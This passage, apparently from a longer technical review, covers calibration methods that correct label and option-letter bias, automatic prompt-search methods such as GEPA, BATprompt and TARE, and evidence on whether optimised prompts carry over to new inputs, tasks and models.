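Guo and Yuan compared contextual calibration and Batch Calibration on newer models, with eight examples in the prompt. In 45 of their 86 test conditions, the model gave one label to at least 80% of inputs and was right at most 60% of the time. Contextual calibration repaired 16 of the 45. Batch Calibration rebalanced the labels in all 45 and restored accuracy in 36. The accuracy result is the stronger evidence, because subtracting the average pulls the scores towards an even split almost by construction. In the nine conditions where accuracy did not recover, the probabilities held no usable information about the input once the bias was removed.

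### When one class really is more common

The inputs in Guo and Yuan's test were split evenly between the two classes, which is the ideal case for Batch Calibration. To see why, let the log-odds be the logarithm of Positive's probability divided by Negative's. Suppose the prompt adds a bias *b* to the log-odds of every review, and the review's own content adds *s* if it is positive and subtracts *s* if it is negative. If a share π of the batch is positive, the average log-odds is

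$$\pi(b+s)+(1-\pi)(b-s)=b+(2\pi-1)s$$

When π is 0.5, the second term disappears and the average is exactly the bias. When π is 0.9, the average is *b* + 0.8*s*. Batch Calibration subtracts this whole average, which removes the bias but also most of the evidence that a typical positive review is positive. Real reviews vary, and any positive review whose content adds less than 0.8*s* will be classified as negative.

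Here is an example with ten reviews, nine of them positive, and a prompt with no bias at all.

| Reviews | Number | Probability of Positive before | Probability of Positive after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly positive | 8 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Mildly positive | 1 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Clearly negative | 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The average log-odds is 1.58. Subtracting it moves the mildly positive review from 0.41 to −1.17, a probability of 0.24. The model classified all ten reviews correctly before the correction but only nine after it. Contextual calibration would not make this mistake, because its "N/A" query doesn't depend on which reviews arrive.

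Classes are often uneven in practice. Most comments that pass through an abuse filter, for example, are harmless, so a method that assumes an even split would flag too many. Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) confirmed this weakness in *When Punctuation Matters* by making one class 90% of the data in each of 52 tasks. The weakness may also explain some of the losses in the original paper. In one case, PaLM 2-S prompted without examples fell from 86% to 68% on CB, an inference test with only 56 questions.

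Zhou and colleagues offer a partial remedy for developers who have labelled data. Their method multiplies $b_y$ by a strength γ, where 0 means no correction and 1 means full correction, and picks the value that scores best on the labelled examples. With 128 labelled examples per class, this raised the average over the 13 tasks from 74.3% to 75.3%. It also raised the score on CB from 75% to 84% when the prompt contained one example per class. But a developer with that many labelled examples could also use them to search for a better prompt or to fine-tune the model.

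### Removing a preference for option letters

In multiple-choice questions, models can also be biased toward particular answer options. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 models on three benchmarks. On one of them, MMLU, which covers 57 school and university subjects, LLaMA-30B scored 53%. Its score rose to 68% when every correct answer was moved to option A, and fell to 41% when every correct answer was moved to D.

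The letters seem to matter more than the positions. Zheng and colleagues measured bias by computing accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is A, B, and so on, then taking the standard deviation of these accuracies. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, it was 5.5 points. Shuffling the letters while keeping the options in place barely changed it, but removing the letters cut it to 1.0. But removing them is not a good remedy, because it lowered most models' accuracy.

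Their method, PriDe (debiasing with prior estimation), assumes that the probability of a letter is the product of two things: a fixed preference for the letter, called the prior, and the model's belief in the option beside it. To separate them, PriDe rotates the options so that each appears once beside every letter. It then averages the log probability of each letter over the rotations. Every letter has been paired with every option, so the options contribute equally to all the averages, and the differences that remain are due to the letters:

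$$\text{prior}(d)\propto\exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{rotations}}\log p(d\mid\text{rotation})\right)$$

Here *d* is a letter and *n* the number of options.

Suppose a model without letter bias would give the tall person a probability of 0.6 and the whispering couple 0.4, but the model has a prior of 0.7 for the letter A and 0.3 for B. With the tall person as option A, it gives A a probability of 0.78. With the options swapped, it gives A 0.61, so it picks the couple instead. The odds in favour of A are 3.5 in the first order and 1.56 in the second. Their geometric mean is 2.33, which equals the prior odds of 0.7 to 0.3. Dividing each option's probability by the prior for its letter, then rescaling, gives the tall person 0.6 in both orders.

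Rotating the options of every four-option question would take four times the computation. PriDe rotates them for only a small sample, typically 5% of the questions, and applies the average prior to the rest, which brings the total to 1.15 times the normal computation. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, PriDe reduced the measured bias by 5.6 points on average and raised accuracy by 1.3 points. Rotating the options of every question reduced the bias by 8.6 points and raised accuracy by 5.7. PriDe thus achieved about two thirds of the reduction in bias but less than a quarter of the gain in accuracy. Much of the extra accuracy from full rotation probably comes from averaging several answers to each question, a form of aggregation.

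PriDe isn't always an improvement. Llama-2-70B had little letter bias on ARC-Challenge to begin with, and PriDe raised it from 2.3 points to 5.2.

A more basic problem is that the probabilities PriDe corrects may not match what the model writes. In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) asked four instruction-tuned models to answer with a single letter, then compared the most probable letter at the first token with the answer in the generated text. For Gemma-7B, the two differed on 57% of MMLU questions, partly because the model tends to begin with a word such as "Answer". The text was right 51% of the time and the first-token letter only 30%. For Gemma-7B and Llama-2-7B, the two models whose answers differed on more than half of the questions, the written answers were less biased than even the PriDe-corrected first-token answers. PriDe did help Mistral-7B, whose two answers differed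 on only 10% of questions.

### Free text and closed models

All three methods assume that the developer knows the possible answers in advance. This makes them harder to apply even to the movie-screen question when the model writes out its choice, because every COPA question has its own two options. Batch Calibration then has no recurring label to average over, and contextual calibration needs a separate "N/A" query for each pair of options. Labelling the options A and B would avoid this but add the letter bias.

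Zhao and colleagues extended contextual calibration to short generated answers by correcting only the first token's probabilities, because in their tasks that token almost determined the rest. For the largest GPT-3, accuracy on factual recall rose from 23.5% to 30.1% without examples but did not improve with four. The first-token method would suit the movie-screen question, where the choice between "The" and "A" decides the answer. It would do little for an essay or a program, whose first word determines almost nothing about the rest. Calibration is similarly difficult for models that reason before they answer, because the conclusion depends on a long text that a placeholder such as "N/A" cannot sensibly elicit.

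GPT-3.5 Turbo returned only text, so Zheng and colleagues estimated its answer probabilities by sampling 100 answers to each question and counting the letters. With these estimates, PriDe cut the letter bias on MMLU from 5.5 points to 2.8 and raised accuracy from 67.2% to 68.0%. The estimates are rough, since an option with a true probability of 60% will typically come out about 5 points too high or too low. Calibration is attractive because it takes little computation, and sampling 100 answers to each question removes that advantage.

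Sadrieh fairly objects that calibration needs new estimates for each setting, but these take little compute for a fixed prompt. Contextual calibration takes three short queries per prompt, however many questions follow. A PriDe prior can sometimes be reused. Priors estimated from one group of MMLU subjects also reduced bias on other subjects and on ARC-Challenge, with a slight loss of accuracy when the subjects were very different.

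Calibration takes more computation when the prompt changes with each question, as in systems that look up the most relevant solved examples for every query. Each new set of examples has its own majority label and last label, so an earlier estimate of the bias may no longer apply. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that making a separate estimate for every query can take too much computation to be practical, but ignoring the differences may reduce accuracy.

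## Does searching for a better prompt make a model less brittle?

Unlike calibration, prompt optimisation works for free-text output and closed models, because it only needs a way to score what the model writes. There is good evidence that it can raise accuracy, but much less evidence that it reduces brittleness.

### The search loop

Most methods repeat the same few steps:

1. Propose one or more new prompts, usually by changing an existing one.
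2. Run the model with each prompt on examples with known answers, and score the outputs.
3. Keep the prompts that score best.
4. Go back to step 1 until the compute budget runs out, then return the best prompt.

For the movie-screen question, the examples would be other COPA questions. A developer might start from "because... Choose between:", test some rewordings on 100 questions, and then reword whichever prompt gets the most right. Each candidate takes 100 model calls, so a search over 50 candidates takes 5,000 calls before the prompt goes into use.

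The more candidates a search tries on the same 100 questions, the more likely it is that the winning prompt scored best by chance. A fair test of the final prompt therefore needs questions the search did not use.

### How the methods propose candidates

COPLE, which Zhan and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces individual words in an instruction. According to Sadrieh, it measures how much each word influences the results on a batch of stand-in tasks, then uses those measurements to replace words one after another. For example, if "plausible" had the most influence in "Select the most plausible cause:", COPLE might try "probable" or "likely" instead. If each of the five words had ten possible substitutes, there would be 161,051 versions of the instruction, but trying one substitution at a time takes only 50 tests. This approach can miss two changes that only help when made together.

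ZOPO, by Hu and colleagues (2024), uses zeroth-order optimisation, which means improving a score without access to its derivatives. To choose what to test next, it fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the scores of untested prompts from those of similar prompts. In its standard form, with each prompt represented by a vector *z*, the prediction is

$$\hat f(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,k(z,z_i),\qquad w=(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}y$$

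Here $z_1,\dots,z_n$ are the prompts tested so far, *y* holds their scores, and *k* measures how similar two prompts are. The matrix *K* holds the similarities between the tested prompts, and σ² accounts for noise in the scores. The slope of $\hat f$ gives the direction in which the score should rise. ZOPO bases *k* on the neural tangent kernel, a similarity measure from the theory of how neural networks learn. Hu and colleagues argue that local optima, prompts that beat all their near neighbours, are common and often good, so a search can settle for one of them and use fewer model calls.

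GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) has a language model read the failures and rewrite the prompt. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, designed it for systems that may call a model several times with different prompts, for example once to write a search query and again to answer the question. One round works like this:

1. GEPA takes a prompt from its pool of candidates and runs it on a small batch of training examples.
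2. It collects the model's reasoning and outputs, the scores, and any text that the scoring produces, such as a compiler's error message.
3. A language model reads this record, looks for the causes of the failures, and rewrites the instruction.
4. If the new prompt does better than the old one on the same batch, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on a validation set.

GEPA chooses each prompt to rewrite from those with the top score on at least one validation example, after dropping any that another prompt matches or beats on every example. Prompts with the top score on more examples are more likely to be chosen. GEPA uses this method because the search can stop finding improvements if it always rewrites the current best prompt. At the end, it returns the prompt with the highest average validation score. On four tasks, this approach raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 48.8 to 61.3, while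 always rewriting the best prompt raised it to 54.9.

COPLE's word swaps are meant to preserve an instruction's meaning, while GEPA's rewrites add to it. In one case, the starting prompt was a single line asking for a search query based on a question and a summary of one document. GEPA's final prompt added an explanation that the first search usually covers only one of the things the question is about, an instruction to look for what was still missing, and examples. Much of GEPA's improvement may come from this advice about the task rather than from wording that happens to suit the model.

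### Accuracy gains against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement learning method that changes a model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The table gives Qwen3-8B's scores on held-out examples.

| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
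| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (delegating requests without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GRPO used 24,000 rollouts per task, where a rollout is one run of the system plus its scoring. GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051, most of them to score candidate prompts on the validation set. GEPA's lead comes mainly from the two document-search tasks, where written advice about what to search for is useful. GRPO did better on AIME, although that test has only 30 problems.

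A longer GRPO run might have narrowed the gap, since Agrawal and colleagues note that recent work with GRPO often uses up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. GEPA also had more detailed feedback, including error messages, while GRPO received only a numerical score.

These scores measure accuracy on new examples. Each comes from a single set of prompts, and the comparison did not test the effect of rewording GEPA's prompts or adding typos. It also did not use GRPO to train the model to ignore wording. The results show that prompt search can compete with changing the weights when the aim is a higher score, but not which approach leaves a system less brittle.

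In another experiment, Agrawal and colleagues reversed the objective, so that GEPA looked for a prompt that lowered the score while still describing the task correctly. The resulting instruction included irrelevant facts, such as that honey never spoils, and cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%. Most of the responses ended with the literal placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer, so the model may have solved many of the problems and then failed to report the result. Software that reads only the last line would miss the answer either way. A deliberate search can evidently find far more damaging wordings than a fixed list of perturbations would include.

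### The best prompt and the safest prompt

Let $A(p)$ be the accuracy with prompt *p*, and $N(p)$ the set containing *p* and its paraphrases. An ordinary search looks for the prompt with the highest score:

$$p_{\text{best}}=\arg\max_p A(p)$$

A robust search looks for the prompt whose worst paraphrase scores highest:

$$p_{\text{robust}}=\arg\max_p\;\min_{q\in N(p)}A(q)$$

These can be different prompts, as in this made-up example:

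| | As written | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 90% | 86% | 58% | 58% |
| Prompt B | 84% | 83% | 81% | 81% |

The ordinary search picks prompt A and the robust search picks prompt B. The better choice depends on whether the wording will change afterwards. If software sends prompt A word for word every time, its users get 90% accuracy and the bad paraphrase is never used. Prompt B is safer if colleagues will edit the prompt or adapt it for other products. Neither search helps much when users write the whole instruction themselves, because they won't be using the chosen prompt.

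Another reason to prefer B applies even when the wording is fixed. If a prompt does well only in one exact wording, its score may be due to luck with the examples used in the search. Luck is a less likely explanation if the prompt's paraphrases also do well. A robust search might therefore find prompts that are more accurate on new questions, even if no one rewords them.

### BATprompt and damaged inputs

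Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-aware Automatic Prompt Optimization*, designed BATprompt to protect against damage to the input, which is the text that fills a template's slots. In the movie-screen question, that would mean a misspelt premise and not a new wording of "Select the most plausible cause:". If $N(x_j)$ is the set of damaged versions of input $x_j$ and $s(p,x')$ is the score on one of them, the aim is roughly

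$$\max_p\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\;\min_{x'\in N(x_j)}s(p,x')$$

Each round of BATprompt starts with an attack, where a language model alters clean examples in up to nine ways. It combines typos, wrong letters and meaningless strings, so that "I like apple" can become "I lide apple.@jjs". It applies synonyms, paraphrases and changes of sentence structure separately, because these would interfere with one another. BATprompt keeps the versions that lower the score most, as long as they stay close to the original.

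The language model then compares the damaged texts with the originals, works out how the instruction should change to handle the damage, and writes new candidate instructions. The candidate that does best on a validation set goes into the next round. Shi and colleagues call the model's guidance a "gradient", by analogy with ordinary training, but it is text and involves no derivatives. They stop after five rounds because performance then starts to fall slightly.

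A revised version of the paper, which renames the method PGO, tests it with GPT-3.5 Turbo on six classification datasets, each with two groups of perturbations. BATprompt's twelve scores average 74.3%, compared with 72.9% for a human-written instruction. (The paper gives BATprompt's average as 73.2%, which doesn't match the individual scores.) BATprompt scores higher than the human-written instruction in all twelve cases, but usually by less than two points.

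BATprompt's lead over an earlier search method, EvoPrompt, is much larger, at 24 points. This gap is weak evidence about robustness, because EvoPrompt produced faulty prompts for some datasets. Its accuracy was 1.5% on one of these datasets, where the task is to sort questions into six types.

A more useful comparison is with BATprompt without its attack stage, which averaged 71% on damaged inputs, worse than the human-written instruction. Adding a mixture of perturbed texts to the search data gave 72%, still no better than that instruction. Optimising a prompt on clean text can thus leave it no better, or slightly worse, at handling damaged text. The search works better when it concentrates on the kinds of damage that lower performance most.

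On text summarisation, BATprompt improved on the next-best method by 7.5% to 46%, depending on the measure of overlap with a reference summary. A prompt optimised against rewording did as well on texts with typos as one optimised against typos. This could mean that robustness to one kind of damage carries over to another, or that the search found a better way to ask for a summary. Comparing the gains on damaged and undamaged texts would help distinguish these explanations, since a generally better prompt should improve both by similar amounts.

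Sadrieh and Štefánik cite ZOPO and BATprompt to support their claim about rerunning the search at test time. But BATprompt's search produces one prompt, which a developer can use for every input to the same task.

### TARE and hard paraphrases

TARE (Textual Sharpness-Aware Evolving) deals with rewording of the instruction itself. Wan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Magic Words*, took the idea from sharpness-aware minimisation, a way of training neural networks that looks for weights whose near neighbours also work well. TARE applies it to prompts and tries to solve the robust problem above. In their experiments, one round had four steps:

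1. A language model writes three paraphrases of the current prompt, with instructions to look for versions that might do worse. TARE tests each on three training examples and picks the worst.
2. A language model reads the current prompt, the worst paraphrase, both sets of scores and comments on the failures, and proposes a revised prompt.
3. TARE tests three paraphrases of the current prompt and three of the revised one, and keeps the prompt whose worst paraphrase does better.
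4. It accepts the result only if the new worst paraphrase also beats the old one on a separate validation set.

The tests on training examples take 27 model calls per round, or 324 over the 12 rounds that Wan and colleagues ran. Validation takes more, since checking one paraphrase on 100 questions takes 100 calls.

Three paraphrases are a small sample from a very large set. If one paraphrase in ten were bad, a random sample of three would contain no bad ones 73% of the time. TARE's paraphrases are not random, which should help. Raising the number from three to eight also made little difference to accuracy.

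It's harder to be sure that the paraphrases are equivalent, because a language model judges this. In one of the paper's examples, the original prompt tells the model to think step by step, and the supposed paraphrase leaves that out. Staying accurate when an instruction is removed is useful, but it's different from being insensitive to wording.

A second version, ATARE, divides a prompt into constraints, such as the output format; advice on method, such as "think step by step"; and style, such as "You are a helpful assistant". It rewrites the style freely but makes only small changes to the constraints, since a loose rewording of an output rule could change the task. But this means ATARE searches least in the part of the prompt where, according to Wan and colleagues, rewording does the most damage.

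They tested both versions on four reasoning tasks with five models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 8B. The baselines were a plain request to reason step by step and two searches that optimise for accuracy, TextGrad and Revolve. The table shows the average gain over TextGrad across all 20 combinations of task and model.

| Model that writes the revisions and paraphrases | TARE | ATARE |
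|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.3 points | 3.6 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.9 points | 3.7 points |

ATARE scored higher than TextGrad in 36 of the 40 comparisons and tied in the other four. Its largest gain was 14 points, for Llama 3 8B on a task that requires tracking objects as people swap them. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, it gained only about one point. Three of the tasks have 100 test questions each, so many of the individual differences could be due to chance, but the overall pattern is consistent.

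These figures give the accuracy of each final prompt exactly as written. Wan and colleagues conclude that their prompts stay accurate under paraphrasing, but they do not report scores for paraphrases of the final prompts. Their results are better evidence for the other benefit of a robust search, which is finding prompts that do well on new questions. When they removed TARE's search for bad paraphrases, accuracy on the original wording fell, which fits this reading. To show robustness, one would have to paraphrase the final prompts from TARE and TextGrad with a different model and compare the worst scores.

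If the prompts are robust, this may be partly because they are more detailed. Wan and colleagues contrast the fragile "Count the items below" with the stable "List the items one by one and count them". The stable prompt also gives a method, similar to the explicit directions Xie and colleagues found in stable instructions.

### The limit of one prompt per task

All these searches end with one prompt for the whole task, so they face Sadrieh's objection that choosing among templates cannot remove brittleness specific to single examples. With $s_{jl}$ again as the score on question *j* under template *l*, the objection comes down to an inequality:

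$$\max_l\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}s_{jl}\;\le\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_l\;s_{jl}$$

The left side is the accuracy of the best single template, and the right side is the accuracy from using the best template for each question. In the earlier four-question example, these are 50% and 100%, and using either template A or template B for the whole task can't close the gap. Sadrieh's interaction fractions suggest that such disagreements between templates are common.

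However, the inequality covers only the templates in the set. A search can write a prompt outside the set that gets all four questions right, and GEPA's long prompts are also outside it. A high interaction fraction among existing templates therefore doesn't limit how accurate an optimised prompt can be. Nor can we use it to predict whether rewording the new prompt would still affect different questions differently.

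The limit also doesn't apply to methods that choose or rewrite the prompt for each input. In the four-question example, such a method could use template A for the first two questions and template B for the others. GEPA's pool contains prompts that do best on different examples, but GEPA identifies them using the correct answers, which a deployed system doesn't have when it chooses a prompt.

*Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* (2025) proposes one way to do this. The method combines each question with every candidate prompt and extracts the vectors at the model's embedding and final layers. It uses these vectors to compute a theoretical limit on how much the input could change without disrupting the output, then uses the prompt with the highest limit. This requires access to the model's internals and extra computation for every question. A stable answer can also be wrong, as in the example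 of the engaged couple.

Other methods rewrite the input. *Robustness of Prompting* (2025) first corrects errors in the input, then writes a guidance prompt for the corrected version. A simpler rewriter could turn every request into one standard wording. If it converted all seven versions of the movie-screen question to "Select the most plausible cause:", the model would receive the same prompt each time and always pick the tall person. If the standard wording were "because... Choose between:", the model would be just as consistent but always pick the whispering couple. A rewriter can therefore remove the variation on a single question, but the quality of the answer still depends on the standard wording. Choosing a better template can't remove that variation for users who write their own prompts. The rewriter must also recognise that the seven requests are equivalent, and if it is a language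 model, it may be brittle too.

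## Do optimised prompts carry over to new inputs, tasks and models?

A developer uses an optimised prompt on questions that were not part of the search, and perhaps later on a related task or a newer model. Sadrieh and Štefánik object that inference-time methods do not generalise, which could refer to any of these uses, and the evidence differs a good deal between the three.

### New inputs

Most of the gain from optimising a prompt usually carries over to new questions of the same kind. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) had GPT-5 revise prompts for two smaller models on five benchmarks. In the 17 runs that ended with an edited prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation examples and 5.2 points on test examples that the search had not used.

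The validation figure is too high because GPT-5 saw validation questions whose results had changed, and many runs kept whichever version scored best on them. This effect was large in a side experiment on deciding whether a piece of evidence counts as hearsay under American law. A search raised accuracy on 64 held-out questions from 69% to 73%, but when the optimiser received those same questions as feedback, accuracy rose to 95%.

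The average also hides many losses. The table gives the changes in accuracy (in points) and the numbers of test questions that went from wrong to right (won) and from right to wrong (lost).

| Task | Model | Validation | Test | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay | GPT-4o-mini | +12.0 | −2.0 | 8 | 9 |
| Hearsay | GPT-4.1 Mini | +20.0 | +2.0 | 7 | 6 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | GPT-4o-mini | +15.8 | +4.8 | 6 | 4 |
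| IFBench | GPT-4.1 Mini | +14.3 | +23.8 | 12 | 2 |
| PUPA (private data) | GPT-4o-mini | +13.3 | +10.5 | 7 | 3 |
| PUPA | GPT-4.1 Mini | +23.3 | +26.3 | 10 | 0 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | GPT-4.1 Mini | +6.2 | −3.3 | 3 | 4 |
| MMLU, six subjects | GPT-4o-mini | +5.5 | +2.0 | 31 | 23 |
| MMLU, six subjects | GPT-4.1 Mini | −0.7 | +2.3 | 17 | 8 |

In total, the edited prompts got 101 questions right that the old prompts got wrong, and 59 wrong that the old prompts got right. Some of these changes are due to chance, but probably not most. When Mitra and Mahmud reran an unchanged prompt on the 42 IFBench questions, one result changed, but when they ran an edited prompt, ten did. An optimised prompt thus behaves like one more template, better on average than the old one but worse on some questions. A developer who looks only at the average could break cases that users rely on.

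An optimised prompt can improve scores on new questions by telling the model how to write answers in the form the test expects. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), a GEPA prompt raised a DeepSeek model's score on held-out problems from the MATH-500 benchmark from 85.2% to 90.8%. The prompt told the model to write only the final answer in a box and to give exact values instead of decimals, so some answers that had narrowly failed to match the expected ones now matched. This is useful if software reads the answers, but it doesn't make the model better at mathematics. The prompt also cut the average response time by 30%, because the model stopped adding explanations after its reasoning.

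### New tasks

Chess allows a direct test of transfer between tasks, because puzzles and full games need related but different skills. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran six prompt search methods on eight models, starting from a one-line prompt that told the model to find the best move. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite improved the most, from solving 26.3% of 559 new puzzles to solving 33.9%. Four models did not improve significantly with any method.

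Three of the models that improved then played up to ten moves against the chess engine Stockfish from each of ten positions, with and without a puzzle prompt. Lesort and colleagues measured regret, which is how much worse a move is than Stockfish's choice, in hundredths of a pawn. Flash Lite's average regret fell from 56 to 53, which was not statistically significant and was small compared with its gain on puzzles. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8 27B blundered so badly that their averages were in the thousands, and the puzzle prompts lowered these by 2% or less. However, with the puzzle prompts DeepSeek was checkmated in 6 of 30 games instead of 9, and Qwen in 9 instead of 14. A few disastrous moves can dominate an average, so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit for these two models.

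Transfer seems easier when the task stays the same and only the material changes. *APO-DD* (Takada, Okatsu and colleagues, 2026) used a version of GEPA to optimise a prompt for Qwen3.5-9B to separate the conversations in a busy group chat, using technical support chats about Ubuntu, an operating system. The best version scored 68.7 out of 100 on new Ubuntu chats, 67.9 on chats about other topics and 66.9 on chats from Slack, a different platform, beating the best hand-written prompt on all three. But the unoptimised starting prompt, combined with a different way of linking messages, scored 66.8 on the other topics and 63.6 on Slack, so optimisation added less there than the comparison with hand-written prompts suggests.

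A prompt search can also overfit its training problems, so that the resulting prompts don't help on others. *p1* (2026) reports that GEPA's prompts for reasoning problems left the model's performance almost unchanged, and attributes this to memorised details. The paper's own method, which trains on a small selection of problems, produced more general prompts whose gains carried over to other reasoning benchmarks. On IFBench, however, this method did worse than GEPA and training on fewer examples caused overfitting, so using fewer examples is not a general remedy.

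### New models

Two studies moved prompts between many pairs of models and got different results. Lesort and colleagues took the best chess prompt from each of seven models and gave it to the other seven models in their test. Accuracy rose in 31 of the 49 combinations, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) moved GEPA prompts between 11 models on the inference test ANLI. Using a prompt optimised for a different model lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average, and about 90% of the individual answers stayed the same.

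A prompt's gain on the model it was written for poorly predicts its gain on others. Flash Lite's prompt, which produced the largest gain on its own model, lowered accuracy for five of the other seven. The only prompt that helped all seven other models came from Jev 1.13, a weak player that picks from the list of legal moves instead of writing text. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.5% to 17.6%, above the 16.3% average from the best search run directly on DeepSeek. On ANLI, the result of moving a prompt between two models also depended on the direction.

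A measurement by Chlenski and colleagues may explain this. They gave all 11 models the same ten alternative prompts and recorded how far each prompt shifted the model's preference between answers on every question. On average, the shifts in one model explained only 9% of the variation in another model's shifts. The same change of wording therefore affects different questions in different models, so an edit that fixes one model's mistakes may not fix another's.

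In *No Loss, No Gain*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested prompts optimised on DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. The prompts usually still beat the initial instruction, but by less than on DeepSeek-V3, and GPT-4.1 did worse with them on one reasoning task.

Outperforming the initial instruction is a weak test of an optimised prompt. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), GEPA's final prompt worked best on DeepSeek-V3.2, but on Claude Sonnet 4.6, hand-written prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning scored higher in both algebra and science. The scores are all multiples of one thirty-sixth, so each test probably had only 36 questions. If so, DeepSeek's gains amount to three questions in algebra and two in science.

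The best evidence for transfer comes from Agrawal and colleagues, who optimised prompts with GEPA on the small Qwen3-8B and used them unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini, a stronger model from another family. The prompts raised the average score over six benchmarks by 9.0 points. Optimising directly on GPT-4.1 Mini raised it by 6.1 points with TextGrad and 5.6 with MIPROv2, another search method. A transferred prompt can therefore outperform one that a weaker method optimised for the target model.

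This comparison doesn't separate how well GEPA finds prompts from how well those prompts transfer. Comparing the Qwen prompts with GEPA prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 Mini itself would isolate transfer. About half of the average gain comes from HotpotQA, a document-search task where the score rose by 27.7 points. The advice in GEPA's prompts on what to search for should help any model that doesn't already search that way.

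### What kind of prompt carries over

Knowledge about the task may carry over to a new model, while adjustments that suit one particular model may not. The clearest support comes from Takada and colleagues, who optimised the task instruction and the chat layout separately. The instruction came to include rules such as checking whether two speakers had already been talking to each other. The layout included lists of participants and labels for messages. On Qwen3.5-9B, only the new layouts improved the results consistently. When transferred to Gemma-4-12B, the new instructions beat the starting prompt in every case where the search had changed the instruction, but most of the new layouts did worse than the original. The part that helped most on the first model therefore carried over worst, which fits Sclar and colleagues' finding about formats.

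The chess results support the same conclusion, though less clearly. The method that did best on Flash Lite produced prompts in which worked examples made up 78% of the text, while the method that did best on Jev produced prompts with long instructions about how to choose a move. But these are only two models, and they differ in many other ways.

Shi, Chen and colleagues designed their method, GRACE, to remove overly specific content during the search. After five failed revisions in a row, it shortens the prompt and replaces instructions tied to particular examples with more general ones. They report that GRACE's prompts transferred better than those of rival methods, as one would expect if specific detail hinders transfer. However, GRACE also uses feedback differently from its rivals, which could also explain the result.

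*Prompts have evil twins* (2023) is harder to reconcile with this explanation. It searches for prompts that make a model respond as it would to an ordinary request, and most of the results are unintelligible to people. It tested 100 such prompts, found using the open model Vicuna, on other models, and more than half got the top rating for faithfulness on every model except Claude 3 Haiku. A prompt evidently doesn't need readable advice to work on another model. However, these prompts only had to convey a request, not improve accuracy on a hard task. The search also started from text written by GPT-4, so some recognisable keywords may have remained.

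Whether a prompt helps also depends on whether the new model has the problem the prompt fixes. The MATH-500 prompt would probably help any model that writes decimals where the scoring program expects exact values, but it would not help a model that already gives exact values. A prompt can therefore fail to transfer because the new model never had the problem, rather than because the prompt is brittle.

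### When a provider replaces a model

A prompt optimised for one model can do worse than an unoptimised prompt on a later one. Customers of a commercial service may have to change models even if their prompts don't carry over. *Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer* (2023) tested prompts for school maths problems that earlier searches had optimised for OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and Google's PaLM 2-L. These prompts generally beat a plain request to reason step by step on text-davinci-003 and on two small open models, but the plain request beat all of them on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a later OpenAI model.

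A model upgrade can improve average accuracy and still make some answers worse. Mitra and Mahmud cite a 2024 study by Ma and colleagues of updates to commercial models used to detect toxic comments. Across the updates, 10.9% of predictions got worse, and in 88% of the cases where overall accuracy improved, some correct predictions became wrong. It is therefore worth comparing the old prompt, a plain prompt and a newly optimised one on the same saved examples, question by question.

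In Mitra and Mahmud's test, optimised prompts kept about two thirds of their validation gain on new questions. Transfer between models is unreliable rather than consistently poor, and there is too little evidence to say much about transfer to new tasks. "Poor transfer" is therefore too strong as a general description. The transfer tests measured only accuracy, not whether a prompt was sensitive to rewording on the new model.

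Repeating the search after a model change is often cheap. Mitra and Mahmud spent between $0.21 and $4.80 on each combination of benchmark and model. Lesort and colleagues ran 141 searches and 24 baseline evaluations for about $800, or roughly $5 each. The price depends heavily on the model. At the rates in the chess study, 5,000 calls with the starting prompt would cost about 85 cents for Flash Lite but $46 for the larger Gemini 3.5 Flash, which writes out far more reasoning. Some tasks also need much longer searches. Takada and colleagues allowed 100,000 model calls per search, and in longer runs a single further improvement sometimes took about another 100,000.

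The labelled examples may cost more than the computation, but developers can reuse them for each new model. Developers also have to repeat fine-tuning when they change the base model.

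## Can a model correct a badly worded prompt, or outvote it?

Suppose a user types "My veiw of the moive screen was blocked". The model could repair the prompt and then answer it, or it could answer the damaged prompt and then check and revise its answer. Researchers call both methods self-correction, but revising the answer has worked less well. Aggregation relies on good wordings to outvote bad ones, without repairing the prompt or the answer.

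### Revising the answer

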